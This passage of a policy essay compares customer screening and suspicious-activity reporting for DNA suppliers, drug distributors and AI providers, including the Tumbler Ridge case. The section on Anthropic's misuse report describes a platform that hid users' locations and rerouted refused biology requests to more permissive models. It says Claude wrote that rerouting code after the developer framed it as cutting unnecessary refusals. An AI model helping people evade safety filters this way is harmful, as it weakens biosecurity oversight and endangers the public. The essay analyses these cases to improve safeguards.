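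Screening rules are no firmer outside the United States. Britain published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed a Biotech Act that would require suppliers to screen, but it needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states. New Zealand also has an initiative, according to *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026). Hopkins argues that American rules may spread screening faster than diplomacy would, because foreign suppliers will have to comply to sell to American grant holders.

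NTI wants Congress to require the checks of every supplier, reseller and machine manufacturer, whoever their customers are, and to have the Commerce Department write binding rules within a year. Bipartisan bills in both chambers, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, already contain most of the text needed. Major American manufacturers have endorsed legislation that covers the whole US market. They have a business reason to, since a law would put the same costs on competitors that now skip the checks.

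DNA screening may also be getting weaker just as governments start to require it. In *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, Monrad, Janika and Tessa (2026) warn that new laboratory methods and more capable AI agents could leave many current screening systems inadequate without improvements. They write for Sentinel Bio, a foundation that has long championed screening. The foundation is funding better systems, but says it would give screening a lower priority if it stopped working well enough. Few funders say that about their flagship project, which makes the rest of the argument easier to trust.

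### Identity checks for computing power

In January 2024 the US Commerce Department also proposed customer screening for American cloud companies, which rent out computing power over the internet. The companies and their foreign resellers would have had to verify the identity of foreign customers and record details such as names, addresses and means of payment. The companies would have had to certify their procedures to the department every year and tell it when a foreign customer trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks.

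The department would therefore have learned about the most worrying customers without holding a list of all of them. Americans were meant to be exempt, but a company can't tell which customers are foreign without asking every customer for some information.

The proposal rested partly on a January 2021 executive order about foreign hackers and partly on President Biden's October 2023 AI order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. A year and a half after the proposal, the Commerce Department had still not issued a final rule.

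*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) goes much further. It proposes identity checks on buyers of computing power, a registry of advanced chips, and checks on where the chips end up after sale, so that governments can stop the training of dangerous AI systems. These checks suit that purpose because training a frontier model takes an enormous amount of hardware, so there are few customers to check and they can't easily hide. The checks would do almost nothing to stop a person from misusing a finished model, since anyone with a laptop can chat with one.

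### Trusted access to AI models

AI companies check customers for their finished models themselves. In April 2025, OpenAI began asking organisations that use its developer interface to verify themselves with a government identity document before they could use some of its most advanced models. An outside company compares the document with the person presenting it. The companies keep the result, and the police would have to make a data request to get it.

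A check like this shows that an account belongs to a real person with a real document. That makes a ban harder to escape and gives the police a name if something goes wrong, but it does not show what the person wants the model for. Aldawsari could have passed it easily, because he was living in Texas under his own name.

Trusted access adds questions about what customers plan to do. OpenAI launched a trusted access programme for cybersecurity in February 2026. Individual security professionals verify their identity, and companies can apply for whole teams. Those who pass get fewer refusals when they ask for help finding and fixing software flaws, although OpenAI still forbids them to steal data or build malware. Two months later, Anthropic took a narrower approach. It gave its Claude Mythos Preview model to a group of invited organisations, including large technology companies and the Linux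 Foundation, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in software that many people depend on.

Trusted access suits cybersecurity fairly well. A tester can show who owns a system and that the owner agreed to the test. A company that maintains widely used software has an obvious reason to look for security flaws in it. Attackers want the same help but usually can't show that the owner gave permission.

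Checking customers is harder in biology. In 2025 OpenAI announced a special access programme for life-science organisations, under which it considers an applicant's purpose and its biosafety and security controls. A DNA supplier asks much the same questions, but about a single order. An AI company approves a person or an institution and then answers thousands of questions on subjects nobody mentioned in the application. An approved account may also end up with a colleague or a thief. An AI company therefore needs to keep monitoring approved users and recheck them from time to time, and scientists who accept this give up some privacy in return for better answers.

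No US law appears to require an AI company to give the government its list of approved users. This keeps users off a government register of people who ask sensitive questions. But it also means outsiders can't tell whether the company approves people sensibly, or whether a small university in a poor country has the same chance of approval as a famous one.

### The scientists in Anthropic's report

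The best public evidence on how customer screening works in AI comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026), which describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could support weapons development. In the first, in May 2026, Claude's safety filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that would have altered chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus, in ways that could help it spread and evade the immune system. Such work can lead to better vaccines, but it can also make a virus more dangerous. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but the work was to take place at a military research institute.

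Although the filter had blocked everything, Anthropic investigated further and found that the request came through a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to AI models. Many were virologists with links to civilian or military institutions in countries where Anthropic does not offer its services. The platform disguised its users' locations and connected them through a service that kept no record of their conversations. Its developers saw the scientists as valued customers who were annoyed by refusals, and built a feature that sent sensitive requests to a competitor's model when Claude would refuse them.

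Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to take down the networks that had hidden the users' location, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and government authorities. The operator returned within days and within weeks was developing the platform from ordinary consumer subscriptions registered to new identities. The platform's users could still reach Claude through other companies. Claude wrote much of the new code that routed biology questions to more permissive models, because the developer described the work as reducing unnecessary refusals. The chikungunya research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of the results.

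In the second case, a bird flu researcher spent several weeks and thousands of messages planning experiments on how the virus adapts to mammals. Anthropic's filters blocked this kind of work on its stronger models, so the researcher used two of the weakest, which the company judged gave mostly clerical help. In the third, a reseller served more than a dozen unrelated customers through one account. One customer used a much stronger model, Claude Opus 5, to write a whole grant application about the family of viruses that includes smallpox in about an hour. The filter allowed it because the stated aim was to weaken the virus.

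The last two cases concerned venoms and toxins. One researcher was designing molecules that might become painkillers, using methods that could also yield harmful compounds. The other was redesigning toxins for a national research programme and told Claude to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. The filters allowed most of this work because Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known weapons of mass destruction.

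Anthropic withheld the scientists' names, institutions and countries. It described them as working scientists and wrote, "We do not assert that they intended harm". Their case shows that customer screening has limits. On paper, many would have done well in a DNA supplier's legitimacy check, since they had laboratories, grants and institutions that approved of their work. A letter from a state institute is also no reassurance if the worry is that the state itself might misuse the research.

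Scientists may not know the real purpose of their own research. Anthropic gives the example of Biopreparat, the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed thousands of researchers. Most of them believed they were doing basic or defensive science, so even an honest interview with one of them would not have revealed the weapons work.

Anthropic cites its rules on where customers may be as the reason it banned the researchers in the toxin cases. Those rules are much easier to apply than a judgement about purpose, but they are a clumsy test. The company examined 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science. A location rule shuts out those civilian scientists and misses dangerous people in approved countries.

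Anthropic concludes that trusted user programmes are "the only safe way to serve frontier biological capabilities". The cases support part of this. Filters that read one request at a time couldn't tell a painkiller project from a weapons project, so somebody has to look at the whole person and their whole programme of work. But the evidence comes only from Anthropic, and the reseller case shows how a trusted programme could fail. If approved customers can resell access, Anthropic has screened those customers but knows nothing about the people they sell to.

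ASPR already asks companies that resell synthetic DNA to carry out the same checks as manufacturers, and the November 2026 policy also covers third-party vendors. An AI provider could do the same by contract, requiring any business that offers sensitive capabilities to its own users to know who they are, keep records and accept audits. Some honest businesses pay for services that store no conversations because they handle confidential medical or legal information, and they would have to choose between that privacy and the most sensitive capabilities.

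Identity documents only partly solve the problem of people returning under new identities. They make it harder to come back after a ban, which matters most when an operator needs many accounts. They can't stop someone who borrows a colleague's account or moves to a competitor. The platform had already built the ability to switch to a competitor into its software.

An AI company may also detect a false identity that others would miss. In another case in the same report, a procurement manager in Moscow used Claude to write to suppliers abroad about goods with civilian and military uses, presenting the buyer as an unnamed research organisation. The manager also used Claude to write briefings for his or her director that openly described the scheme as a way round European trade controls. Each supplier saw one plausible email, but Anthropic saw the emails and the briefings together and banned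 the account.

### Sharing the names of refused customers

Aldawsari cancelled his order with one supplier and went to another, and the platform's users switched from Claude to other models. The obvious answer is for companies to warn each other. Section 314(b) of the USA PATRIOT Act lets American banks share information about customers they suspect of money laundering or financing terrorism, and protects them from being sued for it. Both banks must first register with FinCEN. They must keep the information secure and may use it only for limited purposes, such as deciding whether to open or keep an account. They may not share a suspicious activity report or reveal that one exists.

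ASPR tells DNA suppliers to take unresolved orders to the FBI. It also tells them to protect customers' identities and intellectual property, which gives a supplier a reason not to discuss a laboratory's unpublished work with a competitor. The new policy may indirectly make up for this, because a verified screener used by several suppliers could notice a customer who is refused by one and then tries another. Monrad and colleagues want to go further by building ways to pass signs of misuse from the biology industry to the police, which they call a crucial complement to refusals.

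AI companies share information rather informally. In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, agreed to exchange information about threats, weaknesses in their models and dangerous capabilities. Anthropic passes on findings when an offender also uses other companies' models, as it did with the reseller platform. The companies mostly share information about methods and networks of accounts. That is the right place to start, because a company that learns how a network of false accounts operates can search its own systems for the same pattern and make its own judgment about what it finds.

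A shared list of names would be much more dangerous. Suppose that 10,000 scientists apply for trusted access to an AI model and five of them are dangerous. A quite good check refuses four of the five and only 2% of everyone else. The company then refuses four dangerous people and about 200 harmless ones, so about 98% of the names on its list are there by mistake. These numbers are invented, but the result doesn't depend on them very much.

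If only one company uses the list, a harmless scientist who was refused can apply elsewhere and may well be approved. If every company uses it, they all repeat the first mistake. The scientist may never learn why they were refused, because detailed explanations would also teach dangerous applicants what to say next time. The refusals would also seem to confirm one another, even though they all rest on a single judgement.

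Appeals can greatly reduce the number of mistakes. If nine in ten of the harmless scientists can clear their names and none of the dangerous ones can, about 20 harmless scientists remain flagged alongside the four dangerous ones. Appeals will not be this accurate in practice. OpenAI reinstated the man in the Doe case after he appealed, and if Doe's allegations are true, that was a terrible decision. But the company that had banned him also decided his appeal, and it apparently didn't ask anyone who knew him.

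Older lists offer some useful precedents. ChexSystems keeps records of Americans who have had serious problems with their bank accounts, and banks check these records before opening new accounts. The law on credit reports covers ChexSystems, so people can request their own record and dispute it. By contrast, the US government for years would not tell travellers whether they were on its No Fly List, even when they asked why they could not board a plane. In 2014 a federal judge in Oregon ruled that the government's process for handling these inquiries was unconstitutional.

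An AI company that refuses a scientist access to a powerful model does much less harm than a government that bars someone from flying, and American courts are unlikely to hold the company to the same rules. But the harm will grow as more research depends on these models. If AI companies share names, each entry should include the evidence behind it and an expiry date, and the companies that receive it should have to make their own decision. The person should be able to see the entry and appeal to someone outside the company that wrote it, unless the police need to keep an investigation secret for a time. Without these rules, a virologist could lose access to every leading model at once just because of where they worked.

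## Refusing suspicious orders and reporting them

A company that turns a customer away still has to decide whether to tell the authorities. American drug distributors, which buy medicines from manufacturers and sell them to pharmacies and hospitals, have been required to report suspicious orders for decades. They know what each customer normally orders, yet during the opioid epidemic they shipped huge quantities of addictive painkillers to pharmacies that were supplying the black market, and reported very few of the orders.

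### What the US rule requires

The federal rule, which FindLaw reproduces, requires distributors to report orders of unusual size, pattern or frequency to the local DEA office. In 2018 Congress put this duty into a statute, the SUPPORT Act. According to DEA's *Suspicious Orders (SORS) Q&A*, distributors must now notify both the head of the agency and the agent in charge of the local office.

The DEA doesn't specify how large an order must be to count as suspicious. Each company decides whether to set limits for its customers, and at what level. No single national limit would suit both a village pharmacy and a city hospital, but this freedom lets a careless company set limits so high that they rarely flag an order.

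### The Masters case

In *Masters Pharmaceutical, Inc. v. Drug Enforcement Administration*, Judge Pillard (2017) explained for a federal appeals court what the rule requires in practice. Masters, which supplied pharmacies across the United States, paid the DEA $500,000 in 2009 to settle accusations that it had not reported suspicious orders from rogue internet pharmacies. It also promised to build a proper detection system.

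The new software set a pharmacy's limit for each drug at the most it had ordered in any one of the previous six months. If the pharmacy went over the limit in any 30 days, the software held its latest order. It also held orders that came more often than usual or at unusual times.

A system like this stops many innocent orders. Suppose a pharmacy's orders go up and down at random, with no overall growth. Each of the last seven months is equally likely to be the highest, so the latest month will exceed the previous six about one time in seven. A distributor with 1,000 such pharmacies would hold orders from roughly 140 of them every month, for a single drug. The system also compares each pharmacy only with its own past, so one that has always ordered far too much would look normal.

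Masters' written procedure therefore told staff to investigate each held order. They had to phone the pharmacy for an explanation, check it independently, and get a list of everything the pharmacy had dispensed in the most recent month. They also had to read the pharmacy's file, including notes from any visit. Warning signs included a queue at an odd hour and several cars with out-of-state number plates. If everything was consistent, staff could ship the order. Otherwise they had to refuse and report it.

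The DEA found that on hundreds of occasions Masters staff had neither investigated nor reported held orders. They deleted some, cut others down to a normal size, and shipped what was left. When they did phone a pharmacy, they accepted almost any explanation. One pharmacy said it needed large amounts of oxycodone, a strong opioid, because it served two small nursing homes, and nobody at Masters asked for the homes' names. Another said it was in a building with 60 doctors, and nobody asked what kind of doctors they were. Staff often noted that they were filling an order "with reservation" and still did not report it.

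In 2015 the DEA revoked Masters's registration, which the company needed to sell controlled drugs. Masters argued in court that its software held many innocent orders, so a held order became suspicious only if an employee investigated it and found it suspicious. The DEA's own administrative judge had largely agreed, ruling that Masters had to report only orders likely to end up on the black market. The head of the DEA overruled the judge because suspecting something takes much less evidence than showing it is likely.

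The appeals court sided with the agency. The arithmetic supports Masters's point about its software, but a company can't rely on investigations that it mostly failed to carry out.

The court also said that a distributor can report an unusual order at once and refuse to ship it, without investigating. Alternatively, it can investigate first and, if it resolves every warning sign, ship the order without reporting it. The DEA also lets a distributor ship an order it has already reported if its enquiries show that the drugs are unlikely to be diverted. Masters complained that the DEA had expanded this last rule, but the court did not have to decide the point because Masters had lost its registration for failing to report suspicious orders.

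Pillard's remarks about the deleted orders are the most useful part for an AI company. Deleting or shrinking orders may have kept some oxycodone away from bad pharmacies, but it also hid the attempted purchases from the DEA. A pharmacy's attempt to buy an unusual amount is itself powerful evidence that it is operating illegally.

### Few reports and many pills

Larger companies did much the same. In January 2017 the Justice Department announced that McKesson, one of the country's biggest distributors, would pay $150 million. In Colorado, McKesson had processed more than 1.6 million orders for controlled drugs between 2008 and 2013 and reported 16 of them as suspicious, all connected with one customer that it had recently dropped. It had already paid more than $13 million in 2008 over similar failures.

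The DEA accused Morris & Dickson, a Louisiana distributor, of failing to report thousands of unusually large opioid orders (DEA, 2023). The Associated Press reported that the company had filed three suspicious-order reports between 2014 and 2018.

Some of the shipments were easy to spot without software. A congressional committee found that over about a decade distributors sent 20.8 million opioid pills to two pharmacies in Williamson, West Virginia, or nearly 7,000 pills for each of the town's roughly 3,000 residents.

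Distributors had little reason to look closely at orders, because they earned money only on the ones they shipped. In the Masters case, the DEA noticed that one pharmacy was buying oxycodone for $39 when insurers would pay it only $32. An honest pharmacy would lose money on every such sale and have to make up the loss on other products. Masters knew its own prices, so it could have noticed this too, but it was making money on the pharmacy's orders.

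Pharmacy chains had a similar problem one step further down the supply chain. In its $80 million settlement with the DEA in 2013, Walgreens agreed to stop counting controlled drugs toward pharmacists' bonuses. In October 2026, CVS agreed to pay $315 million to settle allegations that for 12 years it had filled unlawful prescriptions for opioids and other controlled drugs (Justice Department, *CVS Agrees to Pay $315M for Illegally Filling Unlawful Opioid Prescriptions*, 2026). The government's 2024 lawsuit accused the chain of acting "to fuel its own profits at the expense of public health and safety" (PBS News, *CVS agrees to pay $315 million to settle Justice Department case*, 2026).

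The lawsuit also alleged that CVS set targets its pharmacists could not meet while checking prescriptions properly, and stopped them from warning one another about particular doctors. The suspicious-order rule covers a different step from filling prescriptions, but any company can create the kind of pressure alleged here by telling staff to be careful and then measuring how fast they work.

### A regulator that lost its reports

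The DEA made poor use of the reports it did receive. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Review of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Regulatory and Enforcement Efforts* (2019) found that the database the agency built in 2008 for suspicious-order reports held reports from eight of the roughly 1,400 manufacturers and distributors required to file them. All eight had signed agreements with the DEA after earlier violations. The others sent their reports to local offices, which had no way of adding them to the database.

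The inspector general's staff then asked local offices in several parts of the country for their reports, and the offices could not find them. One DEA manager called the database a "joke". Local staff could not use it until 2017, nearly ten years after it opened.

GAO's *Drug Control* (2020) found some of the suspicious order reports in accordion folders. Companies used their own definitions of a suspicious order, so their reports were hard to compare. The DEA also had a much larger database, covering more than 72 million drug transactions a year, but rarely used software to search it for unusual patterns. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General found that some companies sent this data monthly and others quarterly, so the DEA had to wait a year for complete data.

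The DEA could also have acted without any reports. It sets the yearly limit on oxycodone production, which more than quadrupled between 2002 and 2013. The DEA did not cut the limit substantially until 2017. From 2013 the agency rarely used its strongest power, an order that suspends a registration immediately. In ordinary cases, the head of the agency took about ten months on average to decide after a judge's recommendation, and the company or doctor could keep trading in the meantime. Some investigators became reluctant to bring cases because they got on so badly with the agency's lawyers.

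This makes it hard to say how many lives better reporting would have saved. A report that a local office put in a folder and lost would not have stopped a shipment. The reports were more useful for punishing distributors afterwards than for stopping pills at the time, because the DEA's main cases against companies relied heavily on what the companies had reported or failed to report. The same question of who reads the reports applies to banks.

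### What has changed since

The SUPPORT Act required a single national database of suspicious orders. The database, which opened in October 2019, requires companies to say why an order looked suspicious, which the old rule did not. At first companies could report by email, fax or telephone instead, but by 2024 the DEA was telling distributors that they had to use the database. GAO now lists all four of its recommendations as carried out. Since 2021 the DEA has used a system that helps its staff spot regional trends and outliers in drug sales.

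The DEA also improved a tool that shows a distributor how many others supply the same pharmacy and how much they sell to it. This helps because a pharmacy can buy from several companies, each of which sees only part of the pharmacy's purchases. When GAO first reviewed the tool, a distributor with thousands of customers had to check them one at a time through a single login.

Some of the most practical reforms came from lawsuits. In July 2021 McKesson, Cardinal Health and AmerisourceBergen agreed to a settlement of up to $21 billion over 18 years with American states. The three distributors must refuse suspicious opioid orders as well as report them, and must use an independent clearinghouse to pool data about where the drugs go. Their sales staff may not influence decisions about which orders are suspicious, and senior managers must regularly oversee the work.

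The rules have changed more slowly. In 2020, the DEA's *Suspicious Orders of Controlled Substances* proposed giving every distributor two formal options for handling a suspicious order and sending all reports to the central database. The DEA published a paperwork notice about suspicious orders in July 2026, but its notices from May to early October that year included no final rule on them.

Not all companies have changed their ways. Law360's *Albertsons Didn't Flag Suspicious Opioid Orders, Judge Hears* describes August 2026 testimony in Washington state's lawsuit against the supermarket chain. Albertsons' vice president of pharmacy compliance said that the company had failed to report its pharmacies' unusual orders, despite explicit instructions from the DEA. Albertsons would have been reporting its own shops, which probably made it less willing to do so.

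Opioid deaths are a poor measure of whether the reforms worked, because illegally made fentanyl, which never passes through a distributor, now causes most of those deaths in the United States. GAO complained in 2020 that the DEA counted its fines, inspections and outreach events but did not measure whether fewer opioids were reaching the black market.

### Europe limits who can buy

The EU law on chemicals for homemade explosives relies less on sellers noticing something odd. Members of the public need a licence to buy the most dangerous chemicals above set strengths. Before granting one, officials must consider why the person needs the chemical, whether something safer would do, how they will store it, and whether they have a criminal record.

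The EU law's 24-hour reporting duty also covers online marketplaces. Sellers must report a suspicious sale but can choose whether to refuse it. That choice can help the police, who may prefer a suspect to believe that nobody has noticed. The drawback is that a shop assistant can legally hand over the goods and report the sale afterwards.

The present law replaced a weaker one from 2013. When the European Commission proposed the change in 2018, it judged that the 2013 law had helped to reduce the threat. It reported that fewer of these chemicals were on sale, partly because some shops had stopped stocking them, and that companies were reporting more suspicious transactions. But it also found that countries applied the rules unevenly, many sellers struggled to tell which products the rules covered, and internet sales were hard to police.

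Its evidence was mostly about sales and reports, and a rise in reports can mean that shopkeepers are more vigilant or more nervous, or that there are more plots. Evidence is also lacking in the US, where the National Academies' *Domestic Chemical Supply Chain* (2018) said that evidence on whether controls on these chemicals work was "largely unavailable". The committee could find out how many companies took part in some schemes, but not how much the schemes reduced the risk. Bombings are rare, so even an excellent law may not visibly reduce their number.

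### Methamphetamine makers adapted

Researchers have much more to measure with methamphetamine, because many people make it and many more end up in hospital. Illegal makers in the United States long depended on an ingredient in ordinary cold medicines, and the government tried several ways to keep it from them.

In *The War on Drugs* (2009), the economists Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied the effects of a DEA operation in 1995. The agency shut down two suppliers that had provided more than half of the ingredients used to make methamphetamine nationwide. The price of the drug tripled, its purity fell from 90% to 20%, and hospital admissions linked to amphetamines fell by half. Dobkin and Nicosia found no substantial fall in violent or property crime. The price was back to normal within four months, and purity and hospital admissions had nearly returned to their earlier levels within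 18 months.

Congress then passed a law in 2006 that required ordinary shops to keep the cold medicines behind the counter, limit how much each person could buy, check identity and record sales. Many states had already adopted similar rules. Police found about 24,000 methamphetamine laboratories, dumps and similar sites in 2004 and about 7,000 in 2007, but the number climbed back to about 15,000 by 2010 as makers found ways round the limits. Oregon and Mississippi went further and required a prescription, and the number of laboratories fell sharply in both states.

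As the number of American laboratories fell, much of the production moved to Mexico, and the supply of methamphetamine did not shrink. When Mexico banned the ingredient, the criminal groups there switched to other chemicals. By 2021 more than 30,000 Americans a year were dying of overdoses that involved methamphetamine or similar stimulants, although many had also taken fentanyl. Governments are still trying to restrict the substitutes, and in July 2026 the DEA proposed adding another group of chemicals to its list of controlled drug ingredients.

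The controls still did some good. A home laboratory can burn down a house or poison the children in it, so closing thousands of them is worth a lot even if the drug comes from somewhere else. Overdoses were also lower for 18 months. But millions of people with colds had to queue at the pharmacy counter and show identification.

An AI provider that blocks dangerous requests should expect similar results. Some users will give up, and others will switch to another company's model or one they can run themselves. Whether blocking is worthwhile depends on how long it delays misuse and how many honest users it annoys. A provider that counts only the requests it blocks will overestimate its success, as a police force would if it counted only the laboratories in its own state.

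### What an AI provider should copy

When a chatbot refuses a dangerous request and nobody reviews it afterwards, the provider has done roughly what Masters did when it deleted an order. The user doesn't get help, at least from that model, but the evidence of the attempt is lost. OpenAI went further than refusing and banned the future Tumbler Ridge attacker's account, but it didn't alert the police at the time.

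A provider has to decide separately whether to refuse a request and whether to report the person who made it. Most people whom a chatbot refuses are curious, careless, or writing a novel, so not every refusal should lead to a report. Someone who asks about a dangerous chemical out of curiosity may need only a refusal. But if someone describes a plan to kill a colleague and then asks for a bus timetable, the provider may need to report them, even though the timetable is harmless. A provider that reviews only the requests its model refused will miss this person.

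Masters also shows why reviewers should write down their reasons. The company's procedure called for staff to note every explanation, so the DEA could treat a missing note as evidence that nobody had phoned. An AI reviewer who dismisses a flag should record what explained it. In the Doe case, such a note could show whether the person who restored the man's account had read his conversations or just accepted his appeal.

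One senior person should also be responsible for each case from the first flag to the final decision, and that person should not report to the head of sales. At an AI company, the work may be split among a team that tunes the automatic filters, another that reviews flags, a third that handles appeals, and lawyers who talk to the police. Doe's warning went to a support worker. The 2021 settlement imposed much the same separation from sales on the drug distributors, which had failed for years to create it themselves.

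Money can influence these decisions in an AI company too, because banning a large business customer whose users keep setting off alarms costs far more than banning one person with a cheap subscription. The company should also be careful about how it measures reviewers. If it rewards them for closing cases quickly, they will learn to accept weak explanations, as the staff at Masters did, and if it rewards them for making referrals, they will report defensively.

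### What doesn't carry over

Other parts of the drug rule don't suit a chatbot. A distributor can notice that a pharmacy has ordered twice its usual amount, but a conversation has no normal size. A user who sends 500 messages in a day may be lonely or busy with a tax return, while a single short question can be alarming. A provider could still look for unusual activity from some business customers. For example, if an account registered for a customer-service chatbot suddenly filled with questions about viruses, that would be a clear departure from its normal pattern.

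The choice between refusing an order and clearing it by enquiry also depends on time. Distributors often ship on the day an order arrives, which leaves a few hours for a phone call, but a chatbot's user expects an answer in seconds. The pharmacy can also justify its order with dispensing records, while most chatbot users can offer only their word. Enquiry before supply therefore works better for trusted access, where an applicant can wait a few days and send documents.

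The legal standard would be the worst part for AI providers to copy. Under the Masters ruling, a distributor must report every unusual order unless it resolves the suspicion. That is tolerable when the customers are licensed businesses that have agreed to inspection. Under the same standard, the hypothetical AI provider with a billion users would have had to clear or report about a million innocent people, on evidence that the DEA's own definition of suspicion describes as "inconclusive or slight".

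## Setting the point at which an AI user is reported

A provider that copied the drug distributors' legal standard would report far too many people. OpenAI made the opposite mistake in June 2025, when its reporting threshold was so high that it told nobody about a user whom some of its staff thought dangerous. Most public argument about thresholds since then has been about that case.

### The Tumbler Ridge case

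OpenAI's software flagged the user's ChatGPT account for "gun violence activity and planning", according to a lawsuit described in OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026). The magazine Mother Jones, which did not disclose its sources, later reported that the user had asked for advice about mass killings set in a real, famous shopping mall (The Canadian Press' *‘Horrifying’: Focus on Tumbler Ridge shooter’s AI chats*, 2026).

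About a dozen OpenAI employees reviewed the conversations. Some saw signs of "an imminent risk of serious harm to others" and recommended telling the Canadian police, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI knew. It chose not to call the police* (2026), which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI's leaders overruled them because the conversations did not meet what a spokesperson later called a "higher threshold". The company banned the account but did not contact the police.

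Lawsuits against OpenAI say that Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, made the decision and that the company put its reputation first. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved or that investigators report to him, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI faces new lawsuits linked to Tumbler Ridge mass shooting* (2026). Who decided matters because an executive responsible for a company's public image has a reason to avoid a referral that might make the news.

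The user then opened a second account, which OpenAI's system for catching returning banned users missed. O'Leary (2026), the company's vice-president of global policy, told the Canadian government that OpenAI found the second account only after the attacker's name became public, and then gave it to the police.

On 10 February 2026 the attacker, by then 18, killed her mother and half-brother at home. She then killed an educational assistant and five children at the secondary school in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in northern British Columbia, before killing herself. She injured about 25 other people.

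The RCMP, Canada's national police force, said after the attack that officers had already been to the home several times over concerns about the attacker's mental health. They had also once seized guns there and later returned them to their lawful owner.

A referral in June 2025 would therefore have reached a police force that knew things OpenAI didn't, and an officer might have connected the conversations with the guns. The referral might also have changed nothing, since the police had already been worried enough to take the guns and had still returned them.

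Canadian ministers summoned OpenAI's executives to Ottawa in late February. In a letter of 26 February, O'Leary then promised direct contacts with the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. Sam Altman, the chief executive, wrote in a letter to the town dated 23 April that he was "deeply sorry that we did not alert law enforcement". David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary" but "grossly insufficient".

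Victims and relatives had begun to sue by then. Global News' *Tumbler Ridge shooting survivors among 30 new plaintiffs suing OpenAI* reported 37 claims after survivors joined in September, and the province of British Columbia has sued too. On 3 December a federal judge in California rejected OpenAI's request to keep the attacker's conversations sealed and allowed only narrow redactions of material such as advice on making weapons, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

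Four days later OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the cases, arguing that it had no legal duty to alert the police. It also defended the chatbot's behaviour. ChatGPT had refused the attacker's prompts more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026).

Those numbers help OpenAI show that its model tried to behave well, but they help much less on the question of what the company could have noticed. A chemical supplier that had turned away the same customer 1,800 times would have had good reason to call the police. Some users who write violent fiction also get many refusals, so a high count alone can't justify a referral, but it is an easy way to decide whose account a person should read next.

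### How OpenAI changed its rule

O'Leary explained the original decision by saying that reviewers "did not identify credible and imminent planning". Apparently, a user could frighten experienced reviewers and still not meet the threshold for reporting, because fear about what someone might do is not evidence of a plan.

The rule OpenAI published on 28 April 2026 uses almost the same words, but replaces "planning" with "risk". The company notifies the police when conversations indicate "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others". The change lets reviewers count signs such as a growing obsession or a recent crisis, and the criteria now allow for a user who never states the target, the means or the timing. Mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. The risk must still be "imminent", and nobody outside the company knows how strictly reviewers interpret that word.

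O'Leary wrote that under the new criteria OpenAI would have referred the account it banned in June 2025. She also wrote that the company had begun refining those criteria with experts "several months ago", which puts the start of the work before the killings. She does not mention any review of the accounts OpenAI had already banned for violence. If the new criteria were ready in time, such a review might have found this account before the killings.

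Any provider that lowers its reporting threshold should recheck the accounts it has already banned. These accounts are a small group, people have already read many of them, and a violent person may still be dangerous months later. The company should review an old case again before reporting it, because the person may have got help or moved away, but the police can find that out more easily than the company can.

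Critics were not satisfied with the change. Futurism's *Too Little, Too Late* pointed out that OpenAI's April statement never mentions Tumbler Ridge. Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, said the company's commitments "do not go far enough". The Next Web objected that the commitments are voluntary and that OpenAI can reverse them at any time. Every other threshold described here is also voluntary and reversible.

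### Anthropic's and Google's rules

Anthropic's wording is broader than OpenAI's, which covers only imminent harm to people. Anthropic's privacy policy, in force since 10 September 2026, lets the company share personal data with the police when it believes in good faith that this is "reasonably necessary" to "prevent serious harm to any person or to property". The harm need not be imminent, so Anthropic could report someone who planned to burn down an empty warehouse next year.

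Google's general privacy policy is similar to Anthropic's. It lets the company share personal information outside Google when it believes in good faith that this is reasonably necessary to protect the safety of its users or the public, as far as the law permits.

Both policies allow the company to report someone but don't commit it to doing so, and a user who reads them can't tell what would lead to a call to the police. OpenAI's rule is more useful because it names a level of danger, so critics can ask whether a particular case reached it. A provider could go further and publish invented examples of cases it would and would not report. People who plan attacks might learn a little from these, but most of them presumably already know that threatening to kill someone attracts attention.

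### Three people whom the companies reported

On 26 September 2026 a woman in Florida allegedly told Claude that she would "shoot up" the Lee County Sheriff's Office. The next day she wrote that she had got a new gun. Anthropic's software flagged the messages, and a human review team read them and told the police. Deputies arrested her at home without incident, and prosecutors filed a felony charge on 30 September, according to *'You are never truly anonymous': Anthropic flags Claude chat to police* (Constantin, 2026).

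The case for referring the woman looks strong. She had named a target and said that she had a weapon, although she gave no date. A reviewer who required a target, a means and a time could not have referred her.

According to the sheriff, she later said that she uses AI like a "diary". That doesn't make the messages harmless, but a court may have to decide whether someone who tells a chatbot about violence has threatened anybody. She is charged under a Florida law against written or electronic threats of mass shootings, so prosecutors do not have to show that she would have attacked anyone. Even a conviction would therefore not show whether the referral prevented a shooting.

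In another Florida case, OpenAI reported a man to the FBI after he repeatedly typed detailed plans to kill his ex-girlfriend and threats against her family. Police arrested him, according to the OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida*. The OECD, an intergovernmental body that keeps a list of AI incidents, labels this summary as AI-generated. According to the summary, the referral plausibly prevented harm. That seems reasonable, because repeated plans against a specific victim are much better evidence of danger than a burst of anger.

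In a third, harder case, Rijo reports that police in Espírito Santo, Brazil, arrested a 36-year-old farmer. They accused him of using ChatGPT for two months to discuss plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack the police. OpenAI had told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil's justice ministry. He spent 54 days in custody before his release on 13 August with an electronic bracelet and an order to stay away from his son.

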